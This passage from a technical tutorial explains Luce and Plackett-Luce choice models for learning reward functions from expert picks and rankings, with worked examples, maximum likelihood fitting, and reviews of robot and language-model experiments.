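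They can come apart when we ask a different question. Suppose the expert must name the worst answer. If the realised rewards contain Gumbel noise and the expert names the lowest, the probability of naming C is

1 − P(C beats A) − P(C beats B) + P(C is best) = 1 − 0.119 − 0.269 + 0.090 = 0.702

If the choice of the worst answer instead follows Luce's axiom with weights exp(−r), the probability is 0.665. Luce proved in 1959 that a model with independent noise of a common shape cannot satisfy the axiom for both best and worst choices unless all the options are equally likely. The proof assumes that, in a pair, naming one option best is as likely as naming the other worst. Yellott's theorem explains why the axiom fails. Looking for the lowest reward means maximising with the signs reversed, and because the Gumbel distribution is asymmetric, its mirror image is not Gumbel. The axiom can hold for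 both choices if the expert reverses the signs of the fixed rewards but not of the noise. That would be an odd way to look for the worst answer, since a random boost to an answer's apparent quality would then make the expert more likely to call it the worst.

### An expert who is paid for randomness

A third route also involves maximisation, but here the expert chooses probabilities instead of options. *Entropy* measures how spread out a set of probabilities π is. It is H(π) = −Σ_a π(a) ln π(a), which is 0 for an expert who always picks the same option and ln 3, or 1.10, for one who picks equally among three. Suppose the expert chooses π to maximise expected reward plus an entropy bonus:

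Σ_a π(a) r(a) + H(π)/β

The derivative of this sum with respect to π(a) is r(a) − (ln π(a) + 1)/β. At the maximum, this derivative must be the same for every option, because otherwise the expert could increase the sum by moving some probability from one option to another. So r(a) − ln π(a)/β is the same for all options, and π(a) is proportional to exp(β r(a)), which is again the softmax.

With β = 1, an expert who always picks A gets a total of 2, and one who picks at random gets an expected reward of 1 plus a bonus of 1.10. The softmax probabilities give 1.58 + 0.83 = 2.41. In general the highest total is

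V(S) = (1/β) ln Σ_{a in S} exp(β r(a))

With β = 1, this is also the average reward of the best option under Gumbel noise, apart from the constant 0.577. In the noise model, the expert receives that reward by picking the option with the highest noisy reward each time. With the entropy bonus, the rewards have no noise, and the expert gives up some expected reward to vary the picks.

The reason for doing that is not obvious. Under expected utility theory, a random choice is worth the average of its outcomes, which here is 1.58, less than the 2 that A offers for certain. Pitis argues that being able to choose is worth more than having the same random outcome imposed, because the chooser can still adapt. On this view, the averaging rule should apply to chance events in the environment but not to the agent's own choices, and the entropy bonus is the extra value of having options.

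Pitis derives the softmax and the bonus together from axioms. *Policy IIA* is the assumption used above, that the odds between two options depend only on their reward difference. If better options must also get higher probability, the functional equation gives the softmax. Under *Value IIA*, an option's probability depends only on how much value the choice set would lose without it, and the function relating the two is the same for all sets. Pitis also assumes that improving an option never lowers the set's value, and that a set with a single option is worth that option's reward.

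The order in which we add options to a set cannot affect its final value. Starting from A alone, adding B and then C must lead to the same value as adding C and then B. Pitis shows that this condition, combined with a similar one for pairs, leaves only one possible relation between the probability of an option and the value lost by removing it:

π(a) = 1 − exp(−β × value lost)

The running example satisfies it with β = 1. All three answers together have a value of 2.41.

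| Answer removed | Value of the remaining pair | Value lost | Probability of picking the removed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.31 | 1.09 | 0.665 |
| B | 2.13 | 0.28 | 0.245 |
| C | 2.31 | 0.09 | 0.090 |

This result depends mostly on Value IIA, which Pitis calls a strong assumption. Ordinary averaging violates it: if all options are equally good, removing one leaves the average unchanged, yet that option's probability is one half in a set of two and one third in a set of three. Given the other axioms, Value IIA is equivalent to requiring that a small increase in an option's reward raise the value of the set in proportion to the option's probability. Someone who doubts that a wrong answer adds value to a set containing a right one has no reason to accept Value IIA. Pitis acknowledges that the axioms do not explain why choice is valuable in itself, and offers them as rules for designing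 an agent, not as a description of how people choose.

The dispute matters little for fitting rewards to single picks, because the likelihood contains only choice probabilities, which follow from Policy IIA and monotonicity alone. The value of a choice set becomes important when one choice leads to another, because the expert must then judge how good it is to reach the next set. In that case, the entropy bonus reappears in the soft Bellman equation.

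### When the probability of being best breaks IIA

Pitis also gives an example in which the probabilities of maximality violate IIA. Option X has a reward of 2 or 5 with equal probability, and option Y independently has a reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability. Option Z always has a reward of 3. The table shows which option Thompson sampling would choose after each possible draw.

| Rewards of X and Y | Best of X and Y | Best of X, Y and Z |
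|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | X | Z |
| 2 and 4 | Y | Y |
| 5 and 0 | X | X |
| 5 and 4 | X | X |

The four rows are equally likely. Without Z, X is best in three rows and Y in one, so the odds of X over Y are 3. With Z available, X is best in two rows and Y still in one, so the odds fall to 2. Z beats X in the one row where X had won with a low reward, but it doesn't beat Y in the row Y wins, because Y's reward there is 4. An expert whose realised rewards follow these distributions would choose with the same probabilities, and no Luce weights can reproduce those probabilities in both choice sets.

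Elsewhere Pitis describes IIA as compelling when actions are genuinely independent. The rewards in this example are independent, so statistical independence does not guarantee IIA. Yellott's theorem shows that even when the noise has the same shape for every option, only the Gumbel shape produces the Luce model. In Pitis's example the shapes differ between options, and a third option can then shift the odds between the other two far more than under equal Gaussian noise, where the odds change from 3.17 to 3.25.

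## From single choices to rankings: the Plackett-Luce model

An expert may rank the options instead of picking only one. The *Plackett-Luce model* describes a ranking as a series of Luce choices. The expert picks the best option, then the best of those that remain, and so on until none are left. *PLMIX* (2016) compares this to drawing from an urn without replacement, and credits the model jointly to Luce's 1959 work and a 1975 paper by Plackett. Economists call the same model the rank-ordered logit.

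With β = 1, the probability that the expert ranks K options in the order a₁, a₂, …, a_K is

P(a₁, a₂, …, a_K) = ∏_{k=1}^{K} exp(r(a_k)) / Σ_{j=k}^{K} exp(r(a_j))

The last factor is always 1 because only one option remains, so a ranking of K options contains K − 1 real choices. The table applies the formula to the running example, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

| Ranking, best to worst | First choice | Second choice | Probability |
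|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.665 | 0.731 | 0.486 |
| A, C, B | 0.665 | 0.269 | 0.179 |
| B, A, C | 0.245 | 0.881 | 0.216 |
| B, C, A | 0.245 | 0.119 | 0.029 |
| C, A, B | 0.090 | 0.731 | 0.066 |
| C, B, A | 0.090 | 0.269 | 0.024 |

The most probable ranking always lists the options in order of reward (El Mesaoudi-Paul, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2020, *Online Preselection with Context Information under the Plackett-Luce Model*). Here the expert still produces a different ranking more than half the time.

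### Sorting noisy rewards

If an expert sorts the options by their rewards plus Gumbel noise, the product formula gives the exact probability of the ranking. This holds even though the expert uses one set of noisy rewards for the whole ranking, whereas multiplying choice probabilities normally requires independent draws for each place.

The waiting times from the previous section show why. The ranking is the order in which the options arrive, and A arrives first with probability 0.665. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so an atom that has not yet decayed is no more likely to decay in the next second than it was at the start. When A arrives, the remaining race between B and C therefore starts over, and B wins it with probability 0.731.

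*Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) proves the result for any number of options. The proof uses the fact that, with Gumbel noise, the size of the highest reward in a set is independent of which option has it. When A comes first, we learn that the higher of B's and C's rewards is below A's, but nothing about which of the two is higher. Gaussian noise lacks this property. With independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the expert prefers B to C 76% of the time overall, but only about 74% of the time when A comes first.

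The result also lets us simulate a ranking quickly by adding Gumbel noise to every reward and sorting once. *PLR* (2026) uses this method to search for a good order for the worked examples in a language model's prompt.

### Subsets, top-k lists and single picks

The probabilities of the three rankings in the table that place B above C add up to 0.486 + 0.216 + 0.029 = 0.731, which is also the probability that the expert would rank B above C if shown only those two. In general, the probability of a ranking of any subset is the Plackett-Luce product taken over that subset alone. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) calls this context independence. An analyst therefore does not need to know whether the expert ranked only the subset or ranked every item and the others were removed later.

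In a *top-k list*, the expert ranks only the best k options, so the product stops after k factors. The unranked options stay in every denominator because the expert could have chosen them each time. The manual for *cmrologit*, the Stata command that fits this model, uses an example from a study by Inge de Wolf, in which human resource managers chose and ranked the best six of 20 fictitious job applicants. The manual's data include only ten applicants per case, so each likelihood has six factors, with a sum over ten applicants in the first denominator and five in the last. This likelihood does not require the manager to be indifferent between the four unranked applicants. In the model fitted to only eight rankings for a research job, a year of work experience multiplies an applicant's weight by an estimated factor of about 18. One applicant's estimated probability of being ranked first is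 0.460 among all ten applicants and 0.715 among just the last three on the list.

When an annotator picks the best of K options, as Ziegler's annotators did with four texts, the result is a top-1 list. The Plackett-Luce product then has only one factor, which is the Luce formula. We can therefore fit one set of rewards to single picks, top-k lists and full rankings together.

Other incomplete rankings require more computation. If an expert names the best two answers without ordering them, we add the probabilities of the two possible orders. For A and B, this gives 0.486 + 0.216 = 0.702. With k unordered options, there are k! probabilities to add. Stata's command does not accept rankings with unordered options like these.

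### When a ranking counts as several independent choices

Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen (2020), in *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking*, state the condition as an axiom called Independence from the Past. For every division of the options into a top group and the rest, the event that the top group comes first, in some particular order, must be independent of how the expert orders the rest. They show that if the axiom holds, the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model.

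The six rankings used earlier to illustrate random utility models violate the axiom. A is above B in 75% of them, but in only half of those that begin with C. An expert who puts the wrong answer first probably has unusual standards, which also affect how they rank the other answers.

Pooling rankings from different experts can violate the axiom even when each expert follows the Plackett-Luce model. Suppose half the experts have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half have 0, 1 and 2. B ranks above C in half of all rankings, but in 68% of those that begin with A, because an expert who ranks A first probably belongs to the first half. As with repeated picks by one person, we should multiply the factors for each type of expert before averaging over the types.

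Stata's command instead assumes that all the managers weigh the applicants' attributes alike. The manual reports a test of whether the weights vary with the size of the firm. It finds no significant evidence that they do (p = 0.19), but with eight rankings the test could detect only very large differences. The formula also uses the same inverse temperature for every place in the ranking. If an annotator thinks hard about the best answer and hurries through the others, the model would need a lower inverse temperature further down the list.

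*Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* (Yellott, 1980) considers models in which each reward is a fixed number plus noise whose joint distribution does not depend on the fixed rewards. It shows that if two such models give the same choice probabilities for every subset of options, they also give the same probability for every ranking. Under these models, rankings therefore provide no more information about the noise than choices from every subset do, even though four options have 24 possible rankings and only four possible first choices.

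In random utility models, choice probabilities do not always determine ranking probabilities. Suppose half of a population ranks four options A, B, C, D and the other half ranks them B, A, D, C. A second population, split evenly between A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D, would choose from every choice set with the same probabilities. Only the rankings show whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. With only three options, the choice probabilities do determine the ranking probabilities, as in the earlier Block-Marschak calculation.

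### Ranking from worst to best

Some people rank by eliminating the worst option first. Suppose an expert does this by Luce choices with weights exp(−r), as in the earlier example of naming the worst answer. The expert names C as worst with probability 0.665, then A as the worse of the other two with probability 0.269, so the ranking B, A, C has probability 0.179, compared with 0.216 when the expert chooses the best option first. The probability of A, C, B rises from 0.179 to 0.216 and that of B, C, A from 0.029 to 0.066, while that of C, A, B falls from 0.066 to 0.029.

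The ranking A, B, C keeps its probability of 0.486, but only because B's reward is halfway between the other two. Yellott gives a short proof of a theorem by Block and Marschak that generalises this. If both directions give the same probabilities for every pair, the weights for naming the worst option must be the reciprocals of the weights for naming the best. A ranking of three options then has the same probability in both directions only if the middle option's reward is halfway between the others. For this to hold for all six rankings, each reward must be halfway between the other two, which is possible only if all three are equal. Therefore, an expert with any preference among the options cannot make independent Luce choices in both directions and produce the same distribution of rankings.

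The cause is the asymmetry of Gumbel noise, as it is for single choices of the worst option. Yellott shows that models with independent symmetric noise of a common shape, such as Gaussian noise, are *reversible*, meaning that they can give every ranking the same probability whether it is built from best to worst or from worst to best. Some models with asymmetric noise are reversible for a limited number of options, but none are reversible for every number of options.

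Yellott found by computer search that, for three options, the two directions never differ by more than 0.05 in the probability of any ranking, and he concluded that the difference would be practically impossible to detect in an experiment. That seems too pessimistic for today's larger data sets, since the differences in the running example would be easy to detect with a thousand rankings in each direction. Stata's manual warns that reversing the order of a ranking does more than change the signs of the fitted coefficients. Analysts should therefore find out, or specify, whether the experts start with the best option or the worst.

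### The link to survival analysis

Medical statisticians use the *Cox proportional hazards model* to study how long patients survive. A patient's *hazard* at time t is the rate of dying at that time among patients like them who are still alive. The model assumes that

hazard of patient i at time t = h₀(t) exp(f(xᵢ))

where h₀ is a baseline shared by everyone and f(xᵢ) depends on the patient's characteristics. The ratio between two patients' hazards therefore stays constant over time. When someone dies, the probability that it was patient i is exp(f(xᵢ)) divided by the sum of exp(f(xⱼ)) over everyone still alive just before. The baseline cancels, and multiplying these factors over all the deaths gives Cox's *partial likelihood*.

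Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, points out that this is the Plackett-Luce formula, with dying in place of being picked and the surviving patients in place of the remaining options. Nagpal replaces the Cox model's time with "utility", but the formula ranks the lowest value first, so this quantity behaves like a waiting time that is shorter for better options.

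According to *Modelling rankings in R* (2018), Allison and Christakis showed in 1994 that software for the Cox model can fit the rank-ordered logit, and Stata's command for that model works this way. Nagpal, who describes the connection as relatively little known, adds an explanation of what it implies for reward models.

In terms of rewards, proportional hazards mean that

P(F(a) ≤ t) = G(t)^{w(a)}

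for every option a and every threshold t, where G is a distribution function that all the options share and w(a) is the option's weight. Gumbel rewards satisfy this because raising the Gumbel distribution function to the power exp(r) shifts it up by r. If two options' rewards have this form, the one with the larger weight is more likely to exceed any threshold. Nagpal concludes that the Plackett-Luce model will probably misestimate preferences about polarising options, which are more likely than others to get both very high and very low ratings.

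For example, suppose half of all annotators give a polarising answer five stars and the other half give it one, while two ordinary answers have independent rewards close to three. The polarising answer wins half its comparisons with each of the others, so Luce weights fitted to pairwise comparisons would be equal for all three answers. The model would then predict that the polarising answer comes first, second and last a third of the time each, but it actually comes first half the time and last half the time.

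Comparisons between two answers could not reveal this failure, because equal weights fit them perfectly. The Plackett-Luce model may also not hold exactly even when one option's reward is more likely than another's to exceed any given threshold, as with Gaussian rewards that have equal spreads and different means. Nagpal's paper contains no experiment, so it does not show how large the errors are in practice.

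### Ranking comparisons by strength

The items in a Plackett-Luce ranking can also be comparisons. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses such rankings to learn how strongly annotators prefer one answer to another. A single comparison shows only which answer won, but a quick decision or agreement between annotators may indicate a large difference in reward.

Suppose an annotator prefers A to C after one second and A to B after three. ResponseRank ranks the comparison of A with C first because the decision was faster. The score of each comparison is the winner's reward minus the loser's, here 2 and 1. The method adds an artificial item, called an anchor, with a score of 0 at the bottom of the ranking. With these scores, the ranking has probability 0.486. Training makes such rankings more probable, which pushes the winners' rewards above the losers' and makes the gap between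 A and C larger than the gap between A and B. The model can therefore learn that B is better than C although the annotator never compared them. With only one comparison and the anchor, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

Because some annotators are faster than others, the method ranks comparisons only within groups, such as comparisons made by the same person. It uses only the order of the response times, so it needs no formula relating them to rewards.

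Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated choices and response times, with 50 training comparisons per run. It matched the Bradley-Terry model with 61–83% of the data. When both used all 50 comparisons, the method was more accurate on new comparisons, at 82.1% versus 77.7% in simulations without noise and 77.7% versus 76.3% in the setting with the noisiest response times. Without the grouping, it was less accurate than the Bradley-Terry model.

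They then trained reward models on MultiPref, a data set of 10,461 pairs of language model answers with four annotations each. The table shows average scores over 30 runs on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models.

| Signal of strength | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 |
| Agreement between annotators | 55.6 |
| Strength stated by the annotator | 53.2 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
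| Random order | 47.7 |

Agreement between annotators helped, and using it the method matched the Bradley-Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. But the agreement signal uses all four annotations of a pair, while the Bradley-Terry model used only one, so the comparison does not show that the method saves annotators work. The gain from stated strength was not statistically significant. Response times did no better than a random order, perhaps because annotators also had to rate and justify their choices while being timed. In small experiments with simulated robots and driving, where the strength signal came from the true rewards, the method generally improved behaviour, but the differences were often within the margin of error.

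## Fitting a reward model by maximum likelihood

We can use the Luce and Plackett-Luce formulas to compute the likelihood of recorded picks and rankings, then look for the parameters θ that maximise it.

### The loss and its gradient

Optimisation software usually minimises, so analysts work with the negative logarithm of the likelihood, or *loss*. For picks and β = 1 it is

loss(θ) = Σₙ [ln Σ_{b in Sₙ} exp(r_θ(xₙ, b)) − r_θ(xₙ, aₙ)]

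where r_θ is the reward function with parameters θ. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, the first term is ln 11.107 = 2.408. A pick of A therefore adds 0.408 to the loss, a pick of B adds 1.408 and a pick of C adds 2.408.

A ranking adds one such term for each place, and the inner sum covers only the options not yet ranked. The ranking B, A, C adds 1.408 for choosing B from all three and 0.127 for choosing A over C, or 1.535 in total.

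The simplest reward model is linear. It is a weighted sum of an option's features φ(x, a), such as the correctness and clarity of an answer, with weights θ. When every choice set is a pair, fitting the model is a logistic regression on the difference between the two options' features, as Liu and colleagues note. For text, the features can be the numbers that a pretrained language model computes internally from the prompt and the answer. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 of them, and GPT-3 has 12,288. If we fit only the weights on these numbers, the reward model is still linear. More often, engineers replace the language model's output layer with one that produces a single number and train the whole network on small batches of comparisons.

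All these models use the same basic gradient. The derivative of ln Σ exp(r(b)) with respect to one option's reward is that option's choice probability. So if the expert picks a, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to r(b) is

1 − P(b) if b is the picked option, and −P(b) otherwise.

Suppose the rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the expert picks B. The observed pick is (0, 1, 0) and the predicted probabilities are (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). The gradient is the observed pick minus the predicted probabilities, (−0.665, +0.755, −0.090). Adding half the gradient to the rewards gives 1.67, 1.38 and −0.05, which raises the probability of B from 0.24 to 0.39. A's reward falls much more than C's because A had a higher predicted probability. If the expert had picked A, the gradient would have been smaller, (+0.335, −0.245, −0.090), because A was already the most likely pick under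 the model.

For the ranking B, A, C we add the gradient of the second choice, (+0.119, 0, −0.119), and get (−0.546, +0.755, −0.209).

To get the gradient with respect to θ, we multiply each entry by the derivative of that option's reward with respect to θ and add up the results. In a linear model, this gives the features of the picked option minus the average features the model predicts. The gradient of the full log-likelihood is zero at the maximum, so the feature totals of the picked options must equal the totals the model predicts. For example, if one feature marks correct answers, the fitted model predicts as many picks of correct answers as the data contain.

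### When a maximum exists

With linear rewards, the log-likelihood is concave because its curvature in any direction is minus the variance of the corresponding feature under the predicted probabilities, and a variance is never negative. It therefore has no separate local peaks, and a gradient method with suitable step sizes climbs towards the highest value. With a neural network, the log-likelihood is still concave in the rewards but not in the network's weights, so training from different starting points can produce different reward functions. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so theorists usually require the rewards to sum to zero.

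A concave function may have no maximum, however. If A beats B in all ten of their comparisons, the loss is 10 ln(1 + exp(−d)), where d is A's lead in reward. The loss is 3.13 for a lead of 1, 0.49 for a lead of 3 and 0.07 for a lead of 5, and it keeps falling without ever reaching 0. There is also no maximum when an option never wins. If A, B and C are offered together three times and the picks are A, A and B, the best probabilities are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which would require a reward of minus infinity for C.

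In 1957 Lester Ford found the condition that rules this out. If we draw an arrow from every rejected option to the option the expert picked instead, a unique finite maximum exists exactly when we can follow the arrows from any option to any other. In other words, however we divide the options into two groups, the expert must have picked an option from each group over one from the other at least once. In the example, one more pick of C satisfies the condition. The fitted probabilities are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and A's reward is ln 2, or about 0.69, above the other two.

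Fitting also fails, in a different way, when no comparisons link two groups of options. If experts compare A only with B, and C only with D, we can add 100 to the rewards of both C and D without changing the likelihood. Shared features can fix this, because weights learned from one pair also apply to the other. But features can also recreate the problem of the option that always wins. If some set of weights gives every picked option the highest reward in its choice set, scaling up those weights always lowers the loss further. A large neural network can often fit its training picks this well.

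The usual remedy is *regularisation*, which adds a penalty for large rewards or weights, or equivalently a prior distribution that favours small ones. Coulom used an intuitive version for Go, giving every feature of a move one virtual win and one virtual loss against an imaginary opponent with a reward of 0. An option that has won all ten of its real comparisons against such an opponent then has 11 wins and 1 loss, so its fitted reward is ln 11, or about 2.4. After a hundred straight wins it would be about 4.6. The imaginary opponent also connects groups of options that the experts never compared with each other. This makes the estimates finite, but the gap between two such groups comes from the prior rather than the experts' choices.

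### Coulom's fit to expert Go moves

Coulom's 2007 model is an early example of the whole procedure. It treats each legal move as a team of features and multiplies their strengths to get the move's weight. The logarithm of that weight is a sum over the features, so the reward is linear and the weight is exp(reward). Eight features describe tactics, such as captures and the distance to the previous move. Another estimates who will own the point, based on 63 random games played from the current position. The last describes the local arrangement of stones, using 16,780 shapes that appeared at least 625 times in the training games.

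The fitted strengths are easy to interpret. Putting the player's own stones at risk of immediate capture multiplies a move's strength by 0.06. Capturing enemy stones next to the player's newly threatened stones multiplies it by 30.68. Coulom gives an example of a move with five features whose strengths multiply to about 209. If it competed with 240 moves of strength 1, the model would give it a probability of 209/449, or 47%.

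Some earlier programs had rated a pattern by how often players chose it when it was available. This ignores the competition, like rating a chess player by the share of games won without asking who the opponents were. Coulom's fitting algorithm, called *minorization-maximization*, corrects these frequencies step by step. For options without shared features, each step replaces an option's weight by

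w(a) ← (number of picks of a) / Σₙ (1/Wₙ)

where the sum runs over the choice sets that contain a, and Wₙ is the total weight of the options in set n. If all weights start at 1 and all sets have the same size, the first step gives weights proportional to the simple frequencies. Later steps give more credit for wins against strong alternatives. Each step maximises a simpler function that touches the log-likelihood at the current weights and lies below it everywhere else, so the likelihood can never fall.

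The fit took about an hour of computing time. The model gave the moves played in new games a geometric average probability of 1 in 14.7, compared with 1 in 243 for a uniform guess. A system by Stern, Herbrich and Graepel was trained on 181,000 games and 12 million shapes, far more than Coulom used. It predicted openings much better and the middle of the game much worse, and Coulom attributes this to memorised standard opening sequences. Coulom's playing program won none of 192 games against GNU Go on the full 19×19 board when it didn't use the patterns. It won 37.5% with them, and 57.1% when it also had four times as much time to choose its moves.

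### Constructing the choice set

Every term of the loss contains a sum over the options the expert could have picked. A best-of-four comparison records all four options, but a *demonstration*, such as a physician's written answer or a driver's route, records only the one the expert picked. For demonstrations, the analyst must therefore assume the alternatives or sample them.

If the assumed choice set is too large, the fit treats options that the expert never considered as rejected. Suppose a physician does not know about treatment A and chooses between B and C. If the analyst assumes all three were available, A's fitted reward falls towards minus infinity, however good A is, because the physician never chooses it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they did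 not notice a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

Leaving options out is less harmful under the Luce model. Because of IIA, the odds between B and C are the same whether or not A was available. As long as IIA holds, the analyst can drop A from every set, discard the records in which the expert picked A, and still estimate the gap between B and C without bias. This loses information about A and some precision.

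Freedman and colleagues tested both kinds of error in small simulated grid worlds, with 24 cases for each type of mistake. The simulated person always demonstrated the best route in their choice set. The robot tended to be overconfident about the reward when its assumed set was too small and underconfident when it was too large. In at least half of the cases of each type, the mistake did not make the robot perform worse. The largest losses came when the person's set and the assumed set each contained options missing from the other, and the best option was only in the assumed set. In the worst case, the person's pick is the worst option in the assumed set, so the robot infers roughly the opposite of the true reward.

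Even a small mistake about which options the person considered can distort the inferred reward. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that reached the goal, all of which crossed some lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. It treated this route as rejected, so it inferred a badly wrong reward and performed worse.

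For written answers, the set of alternatives is every possible text. A language model can assign probabilities to these texts without listing them all, because it works one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, with about 128,000 possible tokens at each step for Llama 3. Training the language model to make the expert's answers probable therefore maximises a likelihood over all texts. If the expert follows the Luce model, the logarithm of the fitted probability serves as a reward. But this likelihood treats every text the expert didn't write as one they could have written but chose not to, including good answers that never occurred to them.

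The other approach is to sample a few alternatives. Let q(T | a) be the probability that the analyst ends up with the set T when the expert picked a. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a was the expert's pick, given T, is

exp(r(a)) q(T | a) / Σ_{b in T} exp(r(b)) q(T | b)

If the analyst adds alternatives uniformly at random, q(T | b) is the same for every b in T, so it cancels and the ordinary loss is correct. Uniform sampling works for road segments or products, but almost every random string of words is gibberish, so even a poor answer from the expert would beat it.

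Sampling the alternatives from a language model gives more informative comparisons but biases the estimated rewards. Suppose the expert follows the Luce model with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and the language model produces them with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. C appears as a rejected alternative three times as often as A, so minimizing the ordinary loss makes A's estimated reward higher than C's by 2 + ln 3, or about 3.1, instead of 2. In general, the fitted reward is r(a) − ln π(a), where π is the language model's distribution, so we must add ln π(a) to recover r(a).

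SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), a method described by Zeng and colleagues, uses sampled alternatives in this way. It pairs each expert answer with one from the current language model and trains a new version to tell them apart. An answer's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new version to its probability under the old one. When that constant is 1, the bias has exactly the desired effect, because the best possible fit makes the new version's distribution equal to the expert's. The process then repeats with the new version.

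### How much data the fit needs

Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander (2023), in *Learning Rich Rankings*, prove limits on the error of the maximum likelihood estimate when the Luce model is correct. For m picks, the expected squared error, summed over all the options, is at most

c / (m λ₂²)

The constant c depends on the range of the rewards and the size of the largest choice set. λ₂, the *algebraic connectivity*, measures how well the choice sets link the options. It is zero if the options fall into groups that never appear together, and small if only a few choice sets connect large groups. The same number of picks can therefore give much better estimates if the choice sets mix the options well. The proof assumes that no reward exceeds some bound B in absolute value. This assumption replaces Ford's requirement that every group win at least once.

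For ℓ complete rankings of n options, the limit on the total squared error is c_B n/ℓ, so the average squared error per option shrinks in proportion to 1/ℓ no matter how many options there are. No estimator can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. We can't use the formula to decide how many rankings to collect, though, because c_B contains the factor exp(4B), which is 55 for B = 1 and almost 3,000 for B = 2.

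For large samples, the curvature of the log-likelihood gives approximate standard errors. In the running example, A's true lead over C is 2. The standard error of its estimate is about 0.24 with 100 rankings and about 0.36 with 100 single picks, so a ranking of three answers gives about as much information about this lead as two single picks. Longer rankings contain more information, but people find them hard to produce. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) cites a recommendation to ask for preferences over no more than seven options.

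Zhu and colleagues also study rewards that are linear in d features, where the error depends on the number of features instead of the number of options. With n pairwise comparisons, the error shrinks roughly like √(d/n). This guarantee covers only the combinations of features that the comparisons test. The option with the highest fitted reward may have an untested combination and be a poor choice, which is why a later section discusses pessimism.

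Zhu and colleagues also ask whether to fit a ranking of K options as a whole or split it into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treat each as a separate Bradley-Terry comparison. OpenAI split the rankings when it built InstructGPT. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the probability of each pairwise result follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so both methods converge to the correct rewards. Zhu and colleagues show that fitting the whole ranking gives a smaller error in large samples. For finite samples, their upper bound on the error is worse for the whole ranking, by a factor that grows with K, but they think this is because their proof is loose.

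They do not say how large the advantage is, but we can calculate it from their variance formulas. If all the options are equally good, splitting requires about 4% more rankings for the same accuracy when K = 3, 6% more when K = 4, 9% more when K = 5 and 14% more when K = 9. In the running example, it requires about 5% more rankings to estimate the gap between A and C. Splitting is therefore a reasonable shortcut when K is small. But the pairs from one ranking are not independent, so standard errors calculated as if they were independent will be too small.

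### Experiments that train on rankings

*HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025) used the Plackett-Luce loss to learn a reward for a wheeled robot that navigates by camera. The data came from recordings of people steering robots. Annotators answered five yes-or-no questions about the camera images, such as whether the robot could turn left and whether it was in danger. A formula, rather than the annotators, then ranked a grid of possible speeds and turning rates, scoring them by these answers and by their distance from a reference action, usually the human driver's. About 100 of the recordings were short clips that would have ended in a collision or other unsafe behaviour, included so that the training data also contained bad actions.

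The table shows how often the robot reached its goal without a collision in ten trials per setting. Implicit Q-learning trains a policy from recorded data, and the dynamic window approach is a classical route planner.

| Method | Outdoor crosswalk | Low light | Hallway with glass walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning with HALO's reward | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Implicit Q-learning with a hand-written reward | 50% | 10% | 0% |
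| Dynamic window planner with laser sensor | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Dynamic window planner with HALO's reward | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| VANP, a learned camera-based method | 60% | 60% | not reported |

The learned reward clearly beat the hand-written one, even though the hand-written one used laser measurements of distance. The laser-guided planner did as well or better outdoors but could not detect the glass walls. A different training method succeeded in only 10%, 70% and 10% of trials with the learned reward, so the reward was not enough by itself. Seneviratne and colleagues also report that the robot sometimes avoided an obstacle and then turned back into it once it was out of view. The experiment supports learning the reward but does not show that the Plackett-Luce loss was responsible for the improvement, because they did not train a reward model on the same rankings split into pairs.

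Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) made that comparison in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*. Their "expert" was GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can interpret images. It ranked pictures of a simulated robot arm by progress on a task, answering four queries in each of 182 training rounds, each query with a new random set of pictures. One method fitted the rankings with the full Plackett-Luce likelihood, and another split the same kind of rankings into pairs. Two baselines used only two pictures per query. One of them, RL-VLM-F, prompts the model to analyse the pictures before choosing. An oracle with access to the simulator's measure of the task served as a reference. The table shows average success rates over five runs.

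| Method | Pictures per query | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | 3 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Plackett-Luce | 4 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Plackett-Luce | 5 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Split into pairs | 3 | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Split into pairs | 4 | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Split into pairs | 5 | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Single pairs | 2 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| RL-VLM-F | 2 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
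| Oracle | – | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Neither way of fitting the rankings was consistently better. The largest difference, 26% against 7% for pressing the button with five pictures, had a p-value of 0.045, which rose to 0.405 after correction for multiple comparisons. Katkuri and colleagues stress that in each task at least one ranking size made Plackett-Luce competitive, but choosing the best of three sizes after seeing the results favours Plackett-Luce. If splitting the rankings requires only 4% to 9% more data at these sizes, five runs with such variable results were too few to detect the difference.

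Rankings had no clear advantage over single pairs, which is more surprising because each ranking contains more comparisons. Perhaps the model ranked several similar pictures less reliably than it compared two, or something other than the quality of the reward limited the robot. With only one query of three pictures per round, the robot succeeded at the drawer task 49% of the time with Plackett-Luce and 55% with splitting, but individual runs ranged from 0% to 100%.

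### Direct preference optimisation

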